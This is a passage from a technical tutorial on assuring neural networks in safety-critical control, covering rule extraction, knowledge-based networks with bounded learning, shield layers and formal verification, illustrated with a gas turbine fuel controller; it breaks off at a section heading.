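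- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each one. For example, *CORTEX* (2025) reports an average of 12 rules with about 4 conditions each for a network trained on credit data.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that a simple linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs less accurately. Fidelity matters more for assurance, because a reviewer wants to see the network's mistakes. If the turbine network commands 0.7 kg/s after a loss of load, faithful rules must give the same command.

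### Reading a neuron's rules from its weights

Suppose a second network at the turbine recommends when to shut down. One of its neurons has three yes/no inputs:

- A: the shaft speed is above 103%.
- B: the generator's circuit breaker is open.
- C: the speed is rising.

The weights are 4, 3 and 2. The neuron fires if the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 5.5.

| True inputs | Sum | Fires |
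|---|---|---|
| A only | 4 | No |
| B only | 3 | No |
| C only | 2 | No |
| A and B | 7 | Yes |
| A and C | 6 | Yes |
| B and C | 5 | No |
| A, B and C | 9 | Yes |

A subset search finds the rules by trying single inputs, then pairs, then all three. No single input is enough to make the neuron fire. A with B is enough, and so is A with C, so each pair gives a rule. The search drops the set of all three because the shorter rules already cover it. The neuron therefore fires exactly when A is true and B or C is also true.

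In the turbine's terms, the neuron recommends a shutdown when the speed is above 103% and either the breaker is open or the speed is rising. A reviewer can see from the row for B and C that, even with the breaker open and the speed rising, the neuron doesn't recommend a shutdown until the speed passes 103%, which is too late after a complete loss of load.

The engineers add records of load loss and retrain. The weights become 3.9, 3.2 and 2.4, and the threshold stays at 5.5. No weight has changed by more than 0.4, so an engineer comparing the two sets of weights would probably not notice a problem. But the weights for B and C now add up to 5.6, so the neuron fires when any two of the three inputs are true, and this change is obvious in the extracted rules.

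Negative weights need one more step. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, by Craven and Shavlik, gives the example of a neuron with five inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. A rule is valid only if the neuron fires whatever the values of the inputs the rule leaves out. The weights of inputs 1 and 2 add up to 10, but input 5 could reduce the total to 6, so a rule that requires only these two inputs to be true must also require input 5 to be false. The search produces three valid rules, each with three conditions.

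### Many inputs and M-of-N rules

Three inputs have seven subsets to try, and each further input roughly doubles the number, so 20 inputs have about a million. If a rule may also require an input to be false, each input can be true, false or absent from the rule. That makes 3ⁿ possible rules for n inputs, or about 3.5 billion for 20.

Some early methods limited the number of conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that some problems need rules with many conditions, and that a limit that works for one problem may not work for another. Their subset search, which capped the number of rules instead, produced about 300 rules for each of two problems in molecular biology.

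Many of these rules are variations on a single one. If a neuron fires when any 5 of 10 equally weighted inputs are true, a subset search finds 252 rules. An M-of-N rule requires at least M of N conditions to be true, so the single rule "at least 5 of these 10" replaces all 252. The rule for the retrained shutdown neuron is similarly "at least 2 of A, B and C".

Towell and Shavlik's method looks for such rules directly:

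1. Group the weights that are close to each other.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the neuron fires, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights held fixed.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Simplify the rules to M-of-N form where possible.

The rules from step 5 exactly match the simplified network, but steps 2 to 4 have changed the original network. Step 3 is the most worrying for safety. Suppose the shutdown neuron originally had four more inputs, each with a weight of 0.2. If all four are true together with B and C, the sum is 5.8 and the neuron fires. If the training examples contain no such case, the method removes the four inputs, and the extracted rule is wrong for that case. This kind of error is most likely for rare events.

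The method also assumes that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off. The fuel network's neurons output any value from zero upwards, so the method does not suit them.

### Growing a decision tree from the network's answers

A decision tree is a set of rules arranged as a series of questions, and each path from the first question to an answer is one rule. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe Trepan, a pedagogical method that grows such a tree. Trepan needs distinct answers, so for the fuel network the engineers could sort the commands into "up to 0.65 kg/s" and "more than 0.65 kg/s". The method then works as follows:

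1. Run the training inputs through the network and label each one with the network's answer, ignoring the recorded correct flow.
2. Find the question that best separates the two answers, such as "Is the speed above 103%?", and divide the inputs accordingly. Trepan can also use M-of-N questions.
3. If fewer than 1,000 inputs are available for choosing a question, invent more that satisfy the conditions so far, and run the network on them.
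4. Expand next the branch where the tree could gain most fidelity.
5. Stop dividing a branch when nearly all its inputs have the same answer, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 3 is Trepan's main advantage over learning a tree directly from the data, which leaves few examples for the later questions. However, Trepan draws the value of each input separately. It may combine 99% speed with 68% temperature, so part of the tree may describe situations that hardly ever occur.

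Step 4 has a drawback for safety. Trepan ranks branches by

(share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity in the branch)

A branch with 60% of the inputs and 98% fidelity scores 0.012. A branch with 1% of the inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.005, so it is expanded later. If this second branch contains the speeds above 103%, the tree may reach its size limit while it still agrees with the network on only half of those inputs. Engineers can avoid this by growing a separate tree for the hazardous region.

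Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks with a limit of 15 questions per tree. They compared its trees with those learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm.

| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Questions in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
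| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees are small enough to read, and more accurate than those from C4.5. But on gene promoters, the tree's output differs from the network's for one input in seven.

### What 99% fidelity leaves open

Even rules with 99% fidelity disagree with the network on 1 input in 100, and the hazardous inputs may be among them, as they were with the turbine team's rule about 103% speed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns more generally that a simple model of a whole network may smooth away distinct regimes, and it recommends marking the regions where the simple model is unreliable.

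Engineers should therefore measure fidelity separately in each hazardous region. This is quick, because they need to run only the network, not the turbine, and a computer can run the fuel network tens of thousands of times in a moment. By the same formula as for failure-free hours, if the rules and the network agree on all of about 30,000 random inputs from a region, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs there. The result still depends on how the engineers draw the inputs, and the sample could miss a narrow band of speeds.

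*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes between fidelity measured on a finite set of inputs and equality on every input. A reviewer can be sure that every conclusion about the rules also holds for the network only if the two are equal on every input. How the engineers obtained the rules matters less, so Kurd and Kelly's preference for decompositional methods seems too simple. A decision tree learned from the network's outputs and then checked against the network on every input is better evidence than rules read from the network's weights with the small weights ignored.

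Such a check can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a set of rules holds for a network like the turbine's is co-NP-complete. An input that breaks a rule is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can show in reasonable time, for every large network, that no such input exists. The fuel network is small enough to check fully. Wurm also examines whether rules contradict each other and whether they determine an output for every input. A reviewer needs to know both, since a gap in the rules leaves behaviour unreviewed.

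Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. But Craven and Shavlik mention that Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, had developed a method that could verify M-of-N rules. Thrun's method works with ranges of values instead of single inputs, as do later methods that prove properties of networks directly.

Rough rules are still useful for finding hazards. If a reviewer finds a dangerous rule, they can check whether the danger is real by running the network on a few matching inputs. But even if none of the rules is dangerous, the network may be dangerous where it departs from them. *ORCAID* (2026) uses rules to find weaknesses in learned controllers with continuous outputs. It extracts compact rules from a controller and mirrors them, so that a rule for turning left becomes one for turning right. It then runs a test in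 which the mirrored rule overrides the controller's decisions. If performance improves, the controller has a weakness where the mirrored rule applies.

### Recent results on deep networks and learned controllers

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracts decision trees from neural networks that control simulated drones. Five drones exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. The trees had 97.9% fidelity and about 1,800 questions for each drone. A tree that size is too large to understand as a whole, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that reviewers extract the parts that lead to collisions, which have 8 to 15 questions.

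A model checker gave a collision probability of 0.3% per run for the trees, against a limit of 1%. The networks themselves collided in 0.2% of simulated runs. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not a proof. Farooq and Iqbal show that over a run of H steps, with a share ε of disagreements, the networks' collision probability is at most

p_network ≤ p_tree + H · ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

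A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound provides no information. To guarantee the 1% limit this way, ε would have to be at most 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035, which means a fidelity of at least 99.9965%.

They also found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. Whether that is reassuring depends on how often drones are that close. If they are that close 1% of the time, the trees and the networks disagree in about 15% of those situations.

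Fidelity depends heavily on the terms used in the rules. With the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, the trees reached only 78.2%. Adding quantities such as the distance to the nearest target raised fidelity to 97.9% with trees of the same depth. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) suggests the same, comparing two methods on networks that classify scientific papers using the citations between them.

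| Data set | Fidelity and rules, new method | Fidelity and rules, LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% with 77 rules | 78.6% with 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5% with 72 rules | 76.6% with 445 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9% with 31 rules | 69.7% with 153 rules |

More rules usually allow higher fidelity within one method, but here the method with fewer rules is more faithful on all three data sets.

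Exact rules exist too. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, prove that their method, RENTT, turns a network into an equivalent tree if its activation functions consist of straight pieces, as the fuel network's do. Each question in the tree tests a weighted sum of inputs, such as whether −2.0·s + 0.5·t + 2.0 is above zero. Each path ends in a linear formula. For the fuel network at 90% temperature and speeds between 101% and 104%, the formula could be

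fuel flow = 4.78 − 4.0 · s

which gives the 0.70 kg/s at 102% found in the earlier sweep. A reviewer can see at once that the fuel falls too slowly to meet the requirement about 103%. With up to 211 such formulas, this is tedious but possible. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They therefore also calculate how much each input contributes to the output.

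Designers can avoid the gap between rules and network by choosing a suitable network from the start. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks that are themselves logical formulas if every neuron meets a certain condition. If some neurons do not meet it, the method rewrites them approximately and measures the difference. Engineers can also insert rules into a network before training.

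### Using the rules in place of the network

If engineers install the extracted rules in the turbine instead of the network, fidelity to the network no longer matters for safety, because the rules are now the program. Reviewers can read them, trace them to requirements and test every branch, and programmers can correct a bad rule without retraining. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the usage level becomes B1, because the network was used only in development.

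The rules must then be good enough by themselves, and they are often less accurate than the network. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the best network was right in 96.3% of cases and its rules in 94%, so the rules made about 60% more errors. Evidence about the network, such as hours of safe operation, applies to the rules only if the two are equivalent.

Rules with fixed outputs also make a controller's output jump at the boundary between rules. If one rule sets 0.68 kg/s for speeds from 102% to 103% and the next sets 0.64 kg/s up to 104%, the valve jumps back and forth whenever the speed hovers around 103%. Rules whose outputs are formulas, like RENTT's, avoid this.

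Running the rules beside the network as a second channel is less useful because the rules copy the network's learned mistakes. Both channels would give the same wrong fuel flow, and a voter would not detect the error.

### Images and other inputs without named features

Rule extraction works best when each input has a meaning of its own, such as speed or temperature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, none of which is meaningful alone. An engineer could read a rule such as "if pixel 4,812 is brighter than 0.6 and pixel 9,377 is darker than 0.2, report a pedestrian", but could not check it against a requirement, and the rule would fail if the pedestrian moved slightly.

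Expressing the rules in terms of the network's internal neurons may not work any better. Craven and Shavlik explain that a meaningful feature is often spread over many neurons, and that each neuron contributes to several features.

Network size is the other obstacle. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes two decompositional methods for deep networks: DeepRED, which extracts rules layer by layer, and ECLAIRE, which handles larger networks better. But according to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), decompositional methods typically work only for very small networks, because the search grows exponentially. *NEUROLOGIC* combines decompositional and pedagogical ideas to handle modern deep networks. Monke and colleagues expect their exact trees to have difficulty with images.

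Engineers can sometimes divide the task between two networks, one that detects objects and another that decides how to respond to a list such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left". The second network has named inputs, so engineers can extract rules from it and compare them with the requirements for braking. These rules do not cover errors in the first network, such as missing the pedestrian, so engineers need other evidence for the detection network.

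## Building a network from rules and limiting what it may learn

Engineers can also start with rules, rather than extract them only after training, when the network has already learned its mistakes. Experts write what they know about the task as rules, a program converts the rules into a neural network, and training refines them using recorded examples. Engineers then extract the refined rules and read them. With this hybrid network, they can check the rules for hazards before training and decide how far training may change them.

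Starting from rules also helps with rare events. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that training examples often include few or no cases of a small group of exceptions, whereas people can write a rule for as narrow a range of situations as they like. For example, an expert can describe a loss of load in a sentence, even though the turbine's records contain very few of them.

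### Turning a rule into weights and a threshold

Towell and Shavlik's method, KBANN, represents each rule with a neuron. For example, a turbine expert might write, "Recommend a shutdown if the generator's breaker is open and the speed is rising, unless a test is in progress."

Each condition that must be true gets a weight of ω, and each condition that must be false gets −ω. If P conditions must be true, the neuron's threshold is

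(P − ½) · ω

Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. The shutdown rule has two conditions that must be true, so its threshold is 6. The neuron adds up the weights of the true inputs and subtracts the threshold to get x. It then outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is near 1 if x is well above zero and near 0 if x is well below zero.

| Breaker open | Speed rising | Test in progress | Sum of weights | Output |
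|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0.002 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 | 0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 | 0.88 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0.12 |

When a rule applies, the sum is ω/2 above the threshold. Each condition that fails lowers the sum by ω, so if any fail, the sum is at least ω/2 below the threshold. This works for any number of yes/no conditions.

Two rules with the same conclusion need separate neurons. For example, a second rule might recommend a shutdown if the speed is above 103% and a bearing is vibrating. If all the conditions fed one neuron with a threshold of 6, an open breaker and a vibrating bearing would together trigger a shutdown, although neither rule applies. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own neuron and connects both to a final neuron with a threshold of ω/2, so either rule alone can activate it.

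The program also adds inputs that experts consider relevant but the rules do not mention. It adds connections with weights close to zero, which training can strengthen if the experts forgot a condition.

The translation is less exact when rules build on each other, because a true conclusion may be passed on as 0.88 instead of 1. If another rule needs five such conclusions and ω is 4, their weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6, which is below the threshold of 18, so the neuron's output stays below one half. A larger ω solves this, but engineers should still compare the new network with the rules before training it.

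### What training does to the rules

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in molecular biology. One was recognising promoters, which are short stretches of DNA that precede genes. They had 106 examples, half of them promoters, and 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules alone recognised none of the promoters, but after training on 80 examples, the network built from the rules had an error rate of 7.5% on new cases. It was within five percentage points of its final error rate after about 15 examples, while an ordinary network needed more than 50.

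KBANN again did better than the ordinary network with few examples in the other problem, finding the places where a cell cuts superfluous pieces out of a gene. With the largest training set, though, its error rate was about two percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules were too sparse or kept the network from reaching a better solution.

They also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network after they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, or deleted up to 10% of the rules, but it did worse when they reversed 30% of the conditions. They advise including any rule that might be useful but leaving out any that is plainly false. This is good advice for improving average accuracy, but in a safety-critical system, one reversed condition in a rarely used rule may cause an accident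 while hardly affecting the average.

A wrong rule can also be hard to unlearn. The usual training method, which minimises squared errors, multiplies each correction to an output neuron by a(1 − a), where a is the neuron's output. At an output of 0.88 this factor is only about 0.1, so the network corrects a confident mistake slowly. Towell and Shavlik avoided this by measuring error with cross-entropy instead.

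Training can just as easily ruin a good rule. If it lowers the shutdown neuron's threshold from 6 to 3, an open breaker alone is enough to recommend a shutdown, and so is a rising speed. One changed number has turned "and" into "or". Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty that discourages such changes, although they did not use it in these tests. For each weight, with a starting value of ω₀, it adds

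λ · (ω − ω₀)² / (1 + (ω − ω₀)²)

to the error that training tries to reduce, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that moves by 3 costs 0.9λ, and one that moves by 30 costs 0.999λ. The cost never exceeds λ, so the penalty makes large changes less likely but does not rule them out.

A hard limit does rule them out. In the gene-cutting network, Towell and Shavlik fixed the neurons that represented definitions, so training could not alter them. Engineers could also allow small changes. If the shutdown neuron's three weights and its threshold each move by less than 0.5, and the extra connections stay at zero, the neuron still responds to the same combinations of conditions. The tightest case is the last row of the table, where the sum stays below 4.5 + 4.5 − 3.5 = 5.5 and the threshold stays above 5.5.

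Within these limits, however, training cannot change the neuron's decision for any combination of yes/no inputs, so the neuron can learn almost nothing useful. Limited learning makes more sense for rules about quantities, where training can change a fuel flow from 0.40 to 0.45 kg/s without changing the rule's meaning.

### A lifecycle with two rounds of learning

*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) sets out a development process for hybrid networks that includes hazard analysis. The process has three levels. At the symbolic level, people work with readable rules. At the translation level, programs convert rules into a network or extract them from it. Training takes place at the neural learning level. The process goes down from rules to training and back up twice, so its diagram is W-shaped.

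It starts with informal requirements, which are incomplete on purpose. Kurd, Kelly and Austin criticise an earlier lifecycle for demanding a complete specification at the start, since engineers usually choose a neural network because they do not have one. The work then proceeds in this order:

| Stage | Level | Work | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | Symbolic | Experts write rules in a form that a program can translate | Preliminary hazard identification, then functional hazard analysis |
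| Insertion | Translation | A program builds a network from the rules | |
| Dynamic learning | Neural learning | Training refines the rules and may add neurons for new ones | Preliminary system safety assessment between rounds of training |
| Extraction | Translation | A program reads the refined rules back | |
| Refined knowledge | Symbolic | Experts review and correct the rules | Functional hazard analysis of possible later changes |
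| Second insertion | Translation | A program builds the network again, with limits on learning | |
| Static learning | Neural learning | Training adjusts the rules within the limits, even in service | The limits from the previous analysis apply |
| Later extraction | Translation | Engineers read the current rules whenever they need them | |

Engineers use preliminary hazard identification to list the hazards of the whole machine in real-world terms, such as turbine overspeed. They then use functional hazard analysis to examine how each rule could contribute to those hazards. If the rule for 103% speed is critical, they may collect more training records near that speed or add a rule that prevents the hazard.

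During dynamic learning, the engineers regularly extract the rules and check them. If training has raised the fuel flow at 103% speed from 0.40 to 0.65 kg/s, for example, they can correct the rule by hand or prepare new training data that will lower the flow again. They repeat this process until the network performs well enough.

The second functional hazard analysis covers changes that learning might make later. For a network like KBANN, engineers ask what would happen if learning added, removed or reversed a condition. For rules about quantities, they ask how far each number can safely change. They build the answers into the network as limits on learning.

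Dynamic learning differs from static learning mainly in that it may change the network's structure. A network that adds neurons can run out of memory or respond too slowly, and Kurd, Kelly and Austin list both among the failures to prevent. During development, engineers can check for these problems after each round of learning. In service, nobody reviews every change, so static learning keeps the structure fixed and only adjusts numbers within the limits. The turbine network could still adapt to worn blades this way.

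The rules need not cover the whole task, because a network that performs only a safe part of it can also meet the criterion of correct function. For the turbine, the network could handle normal running and leave start-up to a conventional controller.

### Fuzzy rules and the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network

For static learning, the lifecycle needs a network whose parameters people can understand. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) adapt the fuzzy self-organising map. A self-organising map spreads its neurons over the possible inputs so that each neuron represents a region. In the fuzzy version, each neuron is a rule, such as "if the speed is near 103%, set the fuel flow to 0.40 kg/s", that applies to a degree between 0 and 1. Kurd and Kelly add constraints derived from a hazard analysis and call the constrained map a Safety Critical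 Artificial Neural Network (SCANN).

A much simplified controller for the turbine could have three rules. The rule for the highest speed is fixed because a flow of 0.20 kg/s keeps the unloaded shaft at a constant speed.

| Speed | Initial fuel flow | Range allowed during learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or below | 0.60 kg/s | 0.50 to 0.70 kg/s |
| Near 103% | 0.40 kg/s | 0.30 to 0.50 kg/s |
| 104% or above | 0.20 kg/s | None |

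Suppose earlier training has moved the 103% rule to 0.45 kg/s. The next record comes from a day when the grid ran fast and the turbine carried its full load at 103% speed, with a fuel flow of 0.65 kg/s. The training program moves the rule halfway towards the record:

0.45 + 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.45) = 0.55 kg/s

This is above the limit, so the program stores 0.50 instead. The rule stays at 0.50 however many similar records follow. So the network gives too little fuel on such days, and the turbine generates less electricity than it could.

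Between the listed speeds, two rules apply partly. A common design combines them in a weighted average. If rule number *i* applies to degree w_i and has a fuel flow of q_i, the command is

u = (w_1·q_1 + … + w_n·q_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

No degree is negative, so raising any q_i cannot lower u. If every q_i is raised to the highest upper limit of all the rules, u equals that limit. The command can therefore never exceed the highest upper limit and, by the same reasoning, never fall below the lowest lower limit.

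The result is tighter at any particular speed, because only the rules that apply there count. At 102%, the 100% rule applies to degree 1/3 and the 103% rule to degree 2/3. Whatever the network learns, its command there lies between

0.50/3 + 2 × 0.30/3 = 0.37 kg/s and 0.70/3 + 2 × 0.50/3 = 0.57 kg/s

A fixed output clamp would allow up to 1.0 kg/s at the same speed. Averaging the neurons' contributions also limits how much training can change the output. The original turbine network adds them instead, so if training could change each of the 20 contributions by 0.05 kg/s, the total could change by 1.0 kg/s.

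These limits also help after a loss of load. At 103%, the flow is at most 0.50 kg/s, so the speed rises by no more than 3% per second. As the speed approaches 104%, the flow falls towards 0.20 kg/s and the rise stops. Sensor and valve delays let the speed go somewhat above 104%, and the engineers have to show that it still stays below 105%. The unconstrained network would still have commanded about 0.7 kg/s at 102%.

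The argument holds only under two more conditions. For each input, at least one rule must apply, since otherwise the formula divides zero by zero and the command is "not a number". Engineers must also limit where each rule applies. If learning moved the last rule from 104% to 106%, every fuel flow would remain within its range, but at 105% the command could be 0.30 kg/s and the shaft would still be speeding up.

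### The gas turbine study of 2005

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied the lifecycle to a network that had to control an aircraft engine and adapt to changes such as the engine's gradual degradation. They argue that such a controller is more cost-efficient than conventional approaches, and they report performance and safety benefits from tests with a simulation tool and a model of the engine.

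Kurd and colleagues later described constraints that engineers derived by hand from a hazard analysis before deployment and that stayed fixed while the network learned. Some were barriers that allow an action only when certain preconditions hold. At the turbine, such a barrier might forbid a flow above 0.50 kg/s unless the breaker is closed.

The study's simulated engine is a far more realistic test than three rules about shaft speed. But a model contains only the kinds of wear that its builders thought of. The method's success in simulation supports the claim that it can work for engine control, though it provides little evidence about how often an engine in service would leave the conditions for which the limits are valid.

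### Arguing safety rule by rule

The main justification for bounded learning is that engineers can complete the hazard analysis before the network has finished learning. For the 103% rule, they show that every fuel flow from 0.30 to 0.50 kg/s is safe in combination with every permitted value of the neighbouring rules. The analysis then covers all later learning, so they don't have to predict which flow the network will learn. An ordinary network needs new evidence each time its weights change.

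This supports the criterion that the network must not produce a hazardous output. It is weaker evidence that the network works correctly, because a flow of 0.50 kg/s may be safe even when the correct flow is 0.35 kg/s. The engineers still need tests to show that the turbine runs well.

I think the argument is strong for a controller with one or two inputs, but the analysis soon becomes unmanageable as inputs are added. If each input has five levels, such as "very low" to "very high", and every combination needs a rule, two inputs require 25 rules and six require 15,625. At ten minutes per rule, the hazard analysis would take about four hours for two inputs and more than a working year for six. Kurd and colleagues themselves say it is impractical for safety engineers to determine such detailed limits for a controller with multiple inputs. They add that engineers cannot consider each adaptive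 controller separately, since controllers for the fuel, air inlet and exhaust nozzle all affect the same engine.

Fixed limits can also be wrong in an emergency. In an example by Kurd and colleagues, the engine normally keeps a 6.6% margin from compressor surge. To avoid a collision, the pilot may need so much thrust that a 1% margin is safer. A network confined to the normal limits could not provide that thrust.

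They propose changing the limits during flight, using a detailed model that predicts the risks of each option. This solves one problem, but the safety argument now depends on the model's accuracy, and checking every proposed change against the model takes time. Even a switch between two safe sets of limits can cause a sudden jump in the controller's output, so they suggest smoothing functions for the transition.

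Another objection is that experts must be able to write meaningful rules. They can do so for a turbine, and they could for KBANN's promoter network, whose 228 inputs describe 57 positions in the DNA. Writing rules for camera images is as difficult as extracting them, because single pixels have no meaning on their own. Kurd, Kelly and Austin suggest that image filters could replace rules without changes to the lifecycle. A filter that detects vertical edges has a recognisable function, but an engineer would struggle to say how far its values may change before the network misses a pedestrian. The experiments with KBANN and SCANN provide little evidence that the approach would work for perception.

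The rules may also be hard to read back from the trained network. Towell and Shavlik describe the concepts that KBANN learns as incomprehensible to people, and they leave rule extraction to separate methods. A fuzzy map is easier to read because the numbers it stores are the fuel flows in its rules.

### Output layers that cannot violate a constraint

Later work often keeps the limits on what a network may learn but no longer requires the whole network to consist of readable rules. Neurosymbolic AI combines machine learning with explicit rules or logic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges such systems by the assurance they offer. They range from networks trained without any stated requirements, which engineers can only check from outside, to networks whose structure makes it impossible to violate a requirement.

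Of the many systems in between, some turn a logical requirement into a formula that training can minimise, often using fuzzy logic. Like Towell and Shavlik's penalty, this makes violations rarer but doesn't guarantee that the network will meet the requirement on a new input. Others add a shield layer, which assigns zero probability to every output that could violate the requirement.

Suppose a network at the turbine chooses the next step of the start-up procedure. Before ignition, a fan must blow any leftover fuel out of the turbine, because it could explode. With the purge unfinished, the network assigns these probabilities:

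| Next step | Before the shield layer | After the shield layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignite | 0.70 | 0 |
| Continue the purge | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Stop the start-up | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The layer sets the forbidden step's probability to zero and divides the others by 0.30 so that they add up to 1. The turbine therefore continues the purge, even though the network gave ignition a probability of 0.70. Engineers need no rules for the rest of the network, which could be large and take camera images as input. The layer needs a reliable signal that the purge has finished, and at least one step must always be permitted.

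The same idea works for language models. Chiatti and colleagues mention algorithms that guarantee that output follows a given grammar. A model using one to draft turbine settings could never produce a malformed command, but it could still write a correctly formatted 0.7 kg/s after a loss of load.

Chiatti and colleagues also find that it is often easier to put knowledge into these systems than to get explanations out of them. People can give the game-playing system AlphaGo the rules of Go, which prevent illegal moves, but cannot find out from it why a particular move is promising. A shield layer has the same limitation. It enforces the purge but does not show the engineers why the network output the command to ignite, which a hybrid network with readable rules might have done. Chiatti and colleagues consider how to provide such assurances for large systems in complex surroundings a central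 open problem.

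## Proving bounds on a network's behaviour

Formal verification tries to prove that an unmodified network's output meets a requirement for every input in a stated region, whereas a shield layer guarantees the requirement by changing the output. Unlike a test, a proof covers inputs that nobody tried. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for systems with high integrity levels.

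### Writing a requirement as a property

Engineers first have to name a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. For a network f, the property is then

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, call the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. At the turbine, engineers might want to prove two properties:

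1. Output range. The fuel flow is always between 0.2 and 1.0 kg/s.
   If 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.10 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.05, then 0.2 ≤ f(s, t) ≤ 1.0.
2. Low fuel at high speed. Above 103% speed, the fuel flow has fallen to 0.25 kg/s or less.
   If 1.03 ≤ s ≤ 1.10 and 0.60 ≤ t ≤ 1.05, then f(s, t) ≤ 0.25.

A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside Y. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. The second property is false for the turbine network, because the earlier sweep found a flow of 0.66 kg/s at 103% speed and 90% temperature. The engineers can add training records near that point and retrain, but they must then rerun the verifier on both properties, because a proof applies to only one set of weights.

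Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, turned a traffic rule into a property of this kind. Their networks suggest how a car on a motorway should move, based on 84 inputs. The rule is that the network must not suggest moving left quickly when there is a vehicle to the left, so they looked for the highest leftward speed it could suggest in that situation. They had checked that the training data contained no such dangerous moves, but this was not enough to enforce the rule. The maximum was 0.47 m/s for one network and 2.11 m/s for a slightly larger one trained on the same data.

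### Interval propagation on two neurons

A very small network shows why such proofs can be difficult. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons whose results it adds:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Interval propagation calculates a range for each step from the ranges before it:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
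2. Each neuron replaces negative values by zero, so its output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is valid but twice as high as necessary. The first neuron reaches 1 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. Interval propagation does not track this dependency, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. If the requirement were y ≤ 1.2, the method could not determine whether the network meets it.

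Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs zero. If x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the first neuron outputs zero. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1, and the two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Exact bounds take longer to compute. Interval propagation takes little more work than running the network twice, whereas splitting every neuron into "on" and "off" can produce 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. That is about a million cases for the turbine network's 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. The turbine network is still easy to analyse exactly, because with two inputs at most 211 of its million cases can occur.

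Some methods get better bounds without splitting by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

max(0, z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

For the two neurons above, l is −1 and u is 1, so each neuron's output is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. Bounds are rarely exact for larger networks, because the lines allow outputs above the true values and these excesses build up from layer to layer. When x₁ equals x₂, for example, each line allows an output of 0.5 although the true output is 0.

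### Constraint solving, bound propagation, and branch and bound

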